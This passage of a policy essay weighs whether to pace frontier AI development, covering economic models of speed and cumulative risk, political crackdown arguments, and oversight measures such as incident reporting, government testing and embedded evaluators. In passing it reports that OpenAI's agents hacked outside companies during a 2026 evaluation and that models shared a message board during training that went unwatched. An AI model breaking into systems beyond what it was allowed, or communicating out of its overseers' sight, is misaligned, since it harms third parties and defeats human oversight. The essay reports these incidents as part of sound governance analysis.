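If a vaccine has even odds of working and building its billion-dollar factory early would bring vaccination forward by three months, the bet breaks even when each month gained is worth $333 million, which is very little in a pandemic that has closed much of the economy. Some of these bets failed. Australia had ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine that its developers abandoned in December 2020 because recipients could test falsely positive for HIV. Mulligan nevertheless estimates that the accelerated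 approvals of 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, much of them in the wider economy.

This is good evidence that investment can raise the frontier. It is weaker evidence of slack, because companies have a sound reason to wait between phases. If a vaccine fails early, they avoid paying for a large trial. The vaccine trials also got results quickly because the virus was spreading fast, an advantage AI developers can't rely on. Within months, 170 volunteers had caught Covid-19, 162 of them in the placebo group, which showed clearly that the vaccine worked. Developers can't collect this kind of data on a safeguard against a catastrophe that has never happened, and spending more money wouldn't produce it sooner.

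### What French labour law cost in inventions

Good management cannot always avoid the trade-off between caution and speed, although drug reviews and vaccine trials might suggest that it can. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) describes a case in France, where many labour rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up staff committees and share profits. A firm with 48 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and since successful inventions make firms grow, it has a reason to invent less.

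The economists checked this against administrative records and patents. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. They also used changes in foreign demand, which a French firm does not control. When foreign demand rises, firms usually file more patents, but firms just short of 50 employees respond much less. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and reduce the country's innovation by about 5.4 per cent. The loss is in minor improvements, because a firm with a radical invention expects to grow far past 50 employees and the threshold hardly matters to it.

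So rules can reduce invention, and a careful study contradicts the claim that regulation never slows technology. The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. If AI progress slowed by 5.4 per cent, METR's doubling time of 129 days would lengthen to about 136, giving regulators hardly any more time.

The mechanism may not apply to AI. New York's RAISE Act also has a threshold, but the leading developers' revenues are so far above it that they have no reason to stay small. A start-up just below the threshold might still hesitate to grow. The economists also did not set out to measure what French employees gained from the rules, so their study shows how many inventions were lost but not whether the protection was worth that loss.

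### Pacing as insurance against a crackdown

Even some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible argue that caution now saves time later. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying for his subtitle: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht (2026) makes a political version of the argument in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He argues that the worst outcome for a technological optimist is a crackdown close to nationalisation, with the state deciding who may build AI and who may use it. Politicians are most likely to resort to one if AI advances so much faster than they can respond that they feel they have to do something drastic. A moderate pace might prevent that.

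Leicht thinks the speed of progress may frighten politicians even without a catastrophe. If nobody has worked out a careful way to slow it by then, they will use crude ones, such as closing a laboratory or two or banning new models. He separates pacing from safety legislation and thinks a person could oppose most safety rules and still favour pacing, since slower progress gives society time to react and so reduces the need for other interventions.

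The argument has four premises. Unpaced development must make a political shock more likely than paced development does. The shock must lead to a crackdown, the crackdown must cost more progress than pacing would have, and pacing must not itself turn into a long halt. With *p*₀ and *p*₁ as the probability of a shock without and with pacing, *c* as the chance that a shock brings a crackdown, *L* as the years of progress that a crackdown destroys and *D* as the years that pacing costs, pacing is the faster course when

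(p₀ − p₁)cL > D.

Here *L* is a loss of progress, not the governance lag of the earlier sections. If pacing delays progress by one year, a crackdown delays it by ten, and half of all shocks lead to a crackdown, then pacing has to lower the probability of a shock by more than 20 percentage points to save time on average. If a crackdown delays progress by thirty years, a reduction of about 7 points is enough. The inequality leaves out the lives a disaster would take, so the argument applies even to people who care only about speed. Anyone who also cares about those lives has a further reason to pace.

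Drug regulation offers a precedent for a long crackdown. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that their drugs worked. In 1973 Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs per year had fallen by more than half since the law. Critics answered that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries. Still, Congress took thirty years to address slow reviews with the user-fee act, so a large *L* is plausible.

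Nuclear power is the more popular comparison. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a half-joking essay, attributes the industry's stagnation to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and concludes that accelerationists should accept safety measures immediately. But American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was lower than they had expected. France kept building reactors after that accident, while Italy voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, so *c* evidently varies a great deal between countries. One reader of the essay pointed out that the accidents happened in civilian plants, and that any comparison with AI must also consider the arms race. A public backlash might therefore stop consumer AI products while military programmes continue.

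The essay also concludes that if recklessness leads to a crackdown, people who want AI stopped should hope for recklessness. It retracts this at the end, with a reminder that AI safety is not a game, but the conclusion does follow from the premises for anyone who ignores the harm done before the crackdown.

Events in 2026 give the argument only modest support. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, the sort of incident that is supposed to set off a crackdown, but Congress had not imposed one by early December. In *Failing the Future*, another essay on his site, Leicht judges that the industry's hands-off strategy has so far led to a stalemate with a hostile public, with neither a moratorium nor substantive regulation. The June withdrawal was abrupt but lasted only nineteen days. If crackdowns are that short, a pacing scheme that causes a longer delay cannot make progress faster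 overall.

Critics can therefore reply that the delay is certain, unlike the crackdown. Delay also harms people. Amodei, who argues for pacing, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The delay may also last longer than intended. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on self-reinforcing investment, and that a pause would drive investors away, leaving only gradual improvements in computer chips to sustain progress. This objection is much stronger against a full stop than against pacing, which lets companies keep selling products and releasing models. But investors price in expected growth, and nobody can say how much of a slowdown they would tolerate.

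The reply also overstates how certain the delay is. Leicht defines support for pacing as wanting to be *able* to slow AI down, and a society that prepares the means but never uses them loses only the effort of preparing. The crackdown argument therefore supports building the option now much more strongly than using it now.

### How to tell where AI development stands

Several well-placed people have said that AI companies must slow down. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.) Strictly speaking, his claim is about the level of safety. It would justify a slowdown only if the best safety attainable at the present speed, S(*v*), were too low. A company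 can also be unsafe at its present speed because it is careless, in which case it should fix that first.

There are signs of carelessness. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary from August 2026, describes how OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and how OpenAI noticed only after its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. Reading such a channel takes very little effort compared with training a model, so it seems OpenAI could have been more careful without slowing down much. But that judgment relies on hindsight, because searching every experiment for channels that nobody has thought of is much more work than watching a known one.

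Comparing companies would be more informative. If two developers release equally capable models at the same rate and one does better on the same safety tests, the other is below the possibility frontier, and the better one may be too. A company could also record how many days each new safeguard delays the next release. If a long list of safeguards caused no delay, the industry had slack when it adopted them. Once each new safeguard delays a release by weeks, most of the slack is gone. Outsiders can't measure these delays from release dates alone, because a company releases only a few major models a year and has many other reasons for being late.

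The use of computing power is easier to audit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to publish verified accounts of how they use it. In their example, a company devotes 64 per cent to capabilities research and 4 per cent to other research, and leaves 7 per cent idle. A real company with these figures would nearly triple the share for other research, without taking anything from capabilities, if it could put all its idle machines to work on safety. Some idle time is unavoidable, so the real gain would be smaller. Rather than rely on idle machines, Larsen and Dean favour capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing power. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway burst of AI self-improvement, by about a year.

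Measurement is among the safeguards that slow development least. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes tracking how far AI has automated AI research as a relatively modest step that could have disproportionate benefits for forecasting progress and perhaps for steering it. A company that doesn't track this can hardly claim to have tried every safeguard that wouldn't slow it down.

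Once developers have taken the safety measures that don't slow progress, the dispute is over how much delay is needed to reduce risk further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and reads Amodei as believing that an American slowdown could achieve it without much international coordination. The two agree that more safety now requires slower progress, but their estimates of the delay needed differ by years. To narrow the disagreement, researchers could plant hidden flaws in a set of models, give independent teams one month, three months or a year to find them, and compare the results. If the teams find most of the flaws in the first month, a short delay provides most of the available protection. If they are still finding new ones at the end of the year, Lifland's estimate becomes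 more plausible. The test would miss flaws that nobody knows how to plant, which may be the ones that matter most.

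## Formal models of technological speed and total risk

The possibility frontier measured safety by the chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe. That measure can mislead, because a society that develops technology more slowly also spends more years in the dangerous period. Economists have built models that add up the danger over the whole period instead. Some favour speed and others favour caution, mostly because they make different assumptions about the source of the danger.

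### Adding up danger over time

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative risk is then 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. This is slightly below 12 per cent because the hazard rate in later months applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

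If the hazard rate h(t) changes over time, cumulative risk is the area under its curve:

H = ∫ h(t) dt, and the probability of survival is e^(−H).

Cumulative risk, H, can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. If H is 2, for example, the probability of survival is 13.5 per cent. If H grows without limit, the probability of surviving for ever is zero.

Danger can build up in two ways. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which gives this example, traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, for instance by training a model whose properties nobody knows. In Gan's model, transition risk depends on how far the frontier of capability moves, not how fast.

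To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that developers need 24 months to cross a dangerous range of capability. Each month carries a state hazard of 0.01, and the new models they train along the way add a total transition risk of 0.10. Cumulative risk is 0.24 + 0.10 = 0.34, which means a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the developers go twice as fast, the state risk halves to 0.12, so the total falls to 0.22 and the chance of catastrophe falls to 20 per cent. At half the speed, the total is 0.58 and the chance is 44 per cent.

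The fast route is safer in this example because nobody uses the extra time that the slow route provides. If slower development gives researchers two more years to work on safety, the slow route becomes safer once they cut its danger by more than about 41 per cent. The models below differ mainly in whether time, technology or money produces such cuts.

### Why moving faster can lower the total

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. They then add up the danger by level of technology instead of by date:

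H = ∫ h(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA.

The term in brackets is the time the world spends at each level. Doubling the speed over some range of technology halves that time, and so halves the risk from that range. The world reaches the dangerous levels sooner but also leaves them sooner, so in this model speed does not make people less safe. People living through the acceleration may still conclude that it does if they see the hazard rate climb earlier than it otherwise would.

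The conclusion depends on the hazard rate eventually falling towards zero. If it never does, cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the present speed, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. If it falls fast enough, survival is possible and any acceleration improves the odds. Permanent stagnation leads to catastrophe in either case, because the world stays for ever at a level of technology with some positive hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to the technology of 1924. Life might be less dangerous for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would end in catastrophe.

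In the model, all technologies also advance together. A government can instead support vaccines and discourage research that makes it easier to engineer a pathogen, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology. The result therefore concerns general technological progress and applies poorly to a single technology, such as AI, that is advancing faster than the rest.

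### Whether wealth buys safety in time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the danger can eventually fade because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In their model, a planner chooses what fraction *x* of the consumption that technology makes possible to keep, and sacrifices the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production or paying for early detection of pandemics. The hazard rate is a constant times *A*^α *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling *A* doubles the hazard rate, while halving *x* cuts it to a quarter.

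While the society is poor, extra consumption is very valuable, so the planner sacrifices none of it and the hazard rate rises with technology. As the society grows richer, it has more to lose and extra consumption is worth less, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard rate falls. Economists had already described a similar rise and fall in pollution, called the Kuznets curve. With faster growth, the society reaches the safe part of the curve sooner. The prospect of a richer future also makes the planner more careful today, because there is more to protect.

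Long-run survival in this model depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, while above 1 each doubling adds less than the one before. Survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise the planner never sacrifices enough consumption.

The simulation sets γ at 1.5, growth at 2 per cent a year and today's hazard rate at about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rate peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. An error in the assumptions could easily wipe out this small gain.

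The wealth effect is also slow. With the parameters of their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula implies that the hazard rate falls by only 0.4 per cent a year in the long run, which halves it in about 170 years. They chose several of these parameters to make the illustration clear, and the decline speeds up in proportion to economic growth. But even if the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, halving the hazard rate would take about 17 years, while the most dangerous stretch of AI development in Gan's scenario lasts 18 months at full speed. Wealth may explain why societies become safer over a century, but it can hardly protect them during that stretch.

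Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that policy is optimal. They say that if policy is bad enough for long enough, the result can reverse, so that slowing technology reduces risk. They warn against reading their work as a case against regulation, because in their model technology makes the world safer mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### The speed that minimises risk

Transition risk complicates the argument for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard rate at each level of technology is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. The time spent at each level is inversely proportional to speed, so total risk varies with speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change total risk, just as pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the risk from a given number of pulls in Russian roulette. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate and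 halves the time spent at each level, so total risk doubles. AI development could plausibly be like this if developers start each new training run before they have understood the last one.

Policy can offset some of the risk from faster progress, because a planner has reason to take more precautions when progress is faster and riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their equations exaggerate how much policy helps, because some precautions have to be repeated for each new laboratory. Monitoring waste water for new diseases protects against any number of experiments at once, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

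A simple case, which is not theirs, shows how the two kinds of risk combine. Let the world cross a fixed range of technology at speed *v*, with a state hazard of *a* a year and a transition hazard of *bv*² a year. The crossing takes 1/*v* years, so

H = a/v + bv,

which is lowest at v = √(a/b). With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1 the safest speed is 2 and cumulative risk is 0.4. At speed 1 the risk is 0.5, and at speed 4 it is 0.5 again. A society moving at speed 1 can go faster and become safer, so it faces no trade-off. Above speed 2, it has to give up speed to gain safety.

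In the formula, making existing models safer lowers *a* and so lowers the safest speed, because waiting becomes less dangerous. Better testing of new models lowers *b* and raises the safest speed. Defences against today's systems therefore strengthen the case for going slowly, even though their supporters often present them as a way to avoid slowing down.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) focus on this risk-minimising growth rate. They conclude that it is typically positive and may easily be high, and that technological development below this rate involves no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the rate is positive whenever there is any state risk.

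A positive safest speed rules out stopping for ever, which hardly anyone who wants to pace AI proposes, but it leaves open whether AI is now moving faster or slower than that speed. The newsletter still concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes the failure of civilisation more likely. That would follow only if the world were already at or below the safest speed, which the model does not establish.

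### When governance runs on its own clock

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own argument. Let the hazard rate be *A* times *x*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* now stands for the share of the danger that remains despite policies and protective tools. Technology grows as *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*. Governance improves with the calendar, as *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2), and takes no notice of how fast technology moves. Cumulative risk is then

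H = ∫ (1 + t)^(k − 2) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

Cumulative risk, the integral of the hazard rate, is 1/(1 − *k*) for *k* below 1 and infinite for *k* equal to 1 or more. At *k* = 0.5 it is 2. If technology speeds up to *k* = 1.5, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run, even though the hazard rate still falls every year, because a decline of 1/√(1 + *t*) is too slow to keep the total finite. A government that checked only whether this year was safer than last year would see improvement every year and miss the danger.

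Trammell and Aschenbrenner stop there, but the example extends easily to governance that can also speed up. With *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−*m*), the same integration gives

H = 1/(m − 1 − k), as long as k is less than m − 1.

| Technology, *k* | Governance, *m* | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1.5 | 2 | infinite | 0% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 51% |

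Raising *k* from 0.5 to 1.5 and *m* from 2 to 3 leaves cumulative risk unchanged at 2, so faster technology does not have to mean more danger if governance improves correspondingly faster. But the faster technology offsets all the safety gained from better governance. The last row shows that if the society had improved governance and kept technology at its old pace, it would have had a 51 per cent chance of survival.

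The match also depends on there being no governance lag, because *m* measures only how fast governance improves once it is under way. Suppose that governance does nothing until *t* = 1 and then jumps to where it would have been without the delay. In the slow world, with *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 2, cumulative risk rises from 2 to about 2.6. In the fast world, with *k* = 1.5 and *m* = 3, it rises from 2 to about 3.3, and the chance of survival drops from 13.5 to under 4 per cent. The same lag adds about twice as much risk when technology is fast, so a society that wants to speed up safely must shorten its lag as well as improve its rules more quickly.

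One more change connects the counterexample with the argument for speed. So far technology has only added danger, but better AI systems can also help with safety research and defence. Suppose that *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−*m*) × *A*^(−*s*), where *s* measures how much protection technology itself supplies. Cumulative risk becomes

H = 1/(m − 1 − k(1 − s)),

as long as the denominator is positive. If *s* is below 1, faster technology still raises the risk. If *s* is above 1, it lowers it. With *m* = 2 and *s* = 1.5, for instance, raising *k* from 0.5 to 1.5 reduces cumulative risk from 0.8 to 0.57. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result and their counterexample thus disagree about a single assumption, which is whether safety comes mainly from technological progress or from the passage of time. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers implies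 that *s* is above zero. His call for a slower pace in 2026 suggests he thinks it is below 1.

Nobody has measured *k*, *m* or *s* for AI. The formulas show that fast technology and constant risk are compatible in principle, but they leave out the staff, money and votes that real governments would need to raise *m*. They also give an infinite added risk only if the acceleration lasts for ever; it would be finite if, for example, technology sped up for five years and then returned to its old path.

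### Jones and the price of growth

The economist Charles Jones reaches a more cautious result in a model where growth and survival do trade off. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year of use and carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction each year. He stresses that he made up the risk figures.

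Whether to continue AI development for another year depends on how much people value their lives relative to their consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent risk of death, an expected loss equivalent to about 6 per cent of consumption, so it is worth continuing. As people grow richer, they value their lives more highly relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

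How soon that happens again depends on γ. At γ = 1, the value of life rises so slowly that it reaches the limit only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. At γ = 2, it reaches the limit after consumption has risen by 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, while AI raises consumption by only 10 per cent, so society should not use the AI at all at either value of γ.

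A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble, in which society adopts the AI once and either survives or does not. At γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year. Even infinite consumption raises this limit only to 7.1 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

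Jones's model has little to do with speed, so this is weaker support for a trade-off between speed and caution than it looks. In the first version, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and society chooses only how much AI to use. Compressing 40 years of AI progress into ten would leave the one-in-three risk unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner identify this as the Russian roulette case, in which ζ equals 1. Jones's trade-off is between survival and how far AI goes, so it supports a stopping point better than a slower pace.

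Jones also assumes that a society that stops is safe from extinction, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it still faces its existing dangers. This difference explains most of their disagreement. The same logic applies to the calculation about longer lives in Jones's own model. Disease and old age are a state risk for each individual, and AI becomes worth a large gamble once it can shorten people's exposure to them. A person who cares only about humanity's survival would not count that benefit, since humanity can outlive its members.

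Jones acknowledges two omissions that would make the advice more cautious. Safety research might reduce the risk, so it could be best to delay the AI until further research no longer helps. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, although many would consider extinction much worse. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay heavily to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer to forgo transformative AI (AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people) if the risk could not be eliminated.

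### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

All the models described so far treat the size of the danger as known. If people are still finding out how dangerous a technology is, speed also affects what they know when they decide. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of finding out. In learning by doing, people scale up a technology and observe what happens. In learning by waiting, they hold its scale fixed and learn more over time, for example because a side effect takes years to show.

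An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Full use is irreversible and brings a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 if it is not. A year's delay reduces any gain by a tenth. Using the technology fully at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. If a year of waiting reveals whether it is safe, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, because society then uses the technology only if it is safe. But if people learn only from use, waiting just delays the gain, and they do better to try the technology at a tenth of full scale, which is worth about 0.67.

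Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator and a firm that may know more than the regulator does. The firm also favors the technology more than society does, either because others bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains. Scaling up is irreversible. The regulator could tax the technology, set a permanent ceiling or use an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator raises the next cap after good news and leaves it unchanged after bad news.

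Their first theorem states that no rule guarantees society a better worst-case outcome than an adaptive speed limit, where the worst case is taken over everything the firm might secretly learn and every level of keenness the model allows. The limit stops the firm from going faster than the regulator would if it controlled the technology itself. If the firm goes slower, it has probably seen bad news, and because society is less keen than the firm, that news should worry society more. The regulator therefore wants the firm to remain free to slow down.

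Using an earlier model in *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) showed that a firm facing a simple tax on research may continue when society would prefer it to stop. Each month without a disaster adds to the firm's confidence, and the firm may become just optimistic enough to continue at every stage. The possible loss to society under the tax has no upper limit, but a hard cap prevents unlimited losses.

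The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. Many policies look good in advance but become unattractive later, and a firm that expects the regulator to give in will act on that expectation. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when technology comes in a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. This matters for AI because governments have already postponed some of their own rules. However, the proof assumes that the regulator always pursues society's interest, so it does not cover a government that gives way to lobbying.

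Neither theorem determines how fast AI should go. The regulator must first work out its own best path, which requires an estimate of the danger and a way to observe the scale of the technology. The guarantee protects only against ignorance about the firm, so if the regulator's estimate of the danger is badly wrong, the speed limit will be wrong too. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out races between rivals.

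Koh and Sanguanmoo briefly address the argument that slower scaling allows time to build institutions, write legal rules and develop technical protection. They let the technology change from dangerous to safe at a rate that falls as its scale grows, and report that both theorems still hold. Waiting then lets people learn more and may also reduce the danger itself. But the rate is an input to the model. If institutions do nothing with the time, the rate is zero and only the benefit of learning remains.

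### Slow adoption of a fast technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, in which the new technology proves to have many harmful uses and some sectors that have switched cannot go back. The better the technology has become by then, the more damage it does.

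Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance of a later one, but only gradually. In an invented example, there is an even chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster after ten years on average. The probability that it is dangerous is still 27 per cent after ten years without a disaster, and 12 per cent after twenty. The best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm and to extend use only as confidence grows. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

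Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the possible damage is large, it can be better to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Faster improvement raises the damage a disaster would do. It also moves more of the technology's total benefit into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of that benefit. This may not hold at the beginning, when faster improvement also makes the new technology overtake the old one sooner. Unregulated firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

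This advice depends on the assumption that people discover a disaster at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. If people could learn about the danger only by using the technology, slow adoption would also slow learning, and the planner would need enough early use to learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning, so their speed limit can loosen with experience as well as time.

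Trammell and Aschenbrenner often favour faster technological development, while Acemoglu and Lensman favour slower adoption, so their advice conflicts less than it seems to. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at its own rate while a planner holds back its use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also want technology to advance while a planner restricts how people use it. Both results are compatible with fast invention and strict limits on use, and in both, a more valuable or more powerful technology can justify more caution.

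Combining fast AI development with slow adoption works only if the danger comes from use. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026, they were taking part in an evaluation, so limits on how quickly hospitals or banks adopt AI would not have stopped them. Society has to control development to address dangers that arise while developers are still training or testing a model.

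## Ways to make governance respond faster

To control AI development, officials need to learn quickly what is happening inside a few companies and have the power to act on it. They can lose time at each of the five stages of governance lag, from noticing a change to enforcing a rule. Reformers have proposed measures for every stage, and companies and governments have already tried several.

### Incident reports and government tests

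California and New York have set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, but a deadline helps only if everyone knows what counts as an incident. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. Four years later, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

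Companies may also keep quiet about problems because they fear punishment. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga's *Agile AI governance* recommends safe harbours, which protect companies that disclose problems early. American aviation has had one since 1976. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually avoids a penalty. But a safe harbour cannot get companies to report problems they have not noticed.

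After a company reports an incident, investigators still have to gather most of the evidence. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies, METR published an outline of the questions outside investigators should answer and the access they might need. METR's investigation of the incident followed on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. That is quick, given that investigations of air accidents often take a year or more. But a duty to report does not by itself give investigators access to a company's records.

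Government testing institutes, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, try to find dangers before an incident happens. Governments have classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, but Khan points out that they lack access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to test every frontier model before release. Under this plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

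If there were too few testers, models would be released untested under OpenAI's scheme, making them less safe, whereas Anthropic's scheme would delay finished models until they could be tested. Hiring more testers would help in both cases.

Secrecy can also delay testing, because developers do not want to hand over their models and testers do not want to reveal their questions. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the private auditor AVERI and Google avoided this problem when testing Google's Gemini. Both sides approved the testing code in advance, and the hardware certified that it was running only that code. Gemini then answered AVERI's encrypted questions inside a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The method worked, but AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so the public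 did not learn how safe Gemini was.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A test just before release can come too late because the company may already have been using the model internally for months. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment of Anthropic was the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders who watch only public releases do not see that date.

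Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Their job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work on the premises of the banks they oversee.

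Anthropic moved quickly on embedded evaluation. On 18 September, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership in which Anthropic and the consulting firm each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The announcement also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within agreed categories, and that Anthropic decides what falls into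 those categories.

The six have not been there long enough for us to judge them, but METR's earlier work at the company gives some idea of what to expect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. From August to October, METR had much deeper access. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither sought nor received permission to use unreleased models.

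Even so, METR's judgment that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July became public only on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If the time horizon of leading models doubles every 129 days, as METR estimates, it grows by more than 80 per cent in 16 weeks.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

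METR's criticism of the February report is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer. American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot make them leave. But access is not enough if supervisors are not ready to act. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. Its supervisors had noticed many of the problems but were slow to act on them.

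Redaction is the other weak point. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but readers still had to take most of the reasoning on trust. For company transparency reports, Khan suggests that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions. The same arrangement would suit embedded evaluators, because it would keep trade secrets from competitors while giving the evidence to a regulator with the power to act on it.

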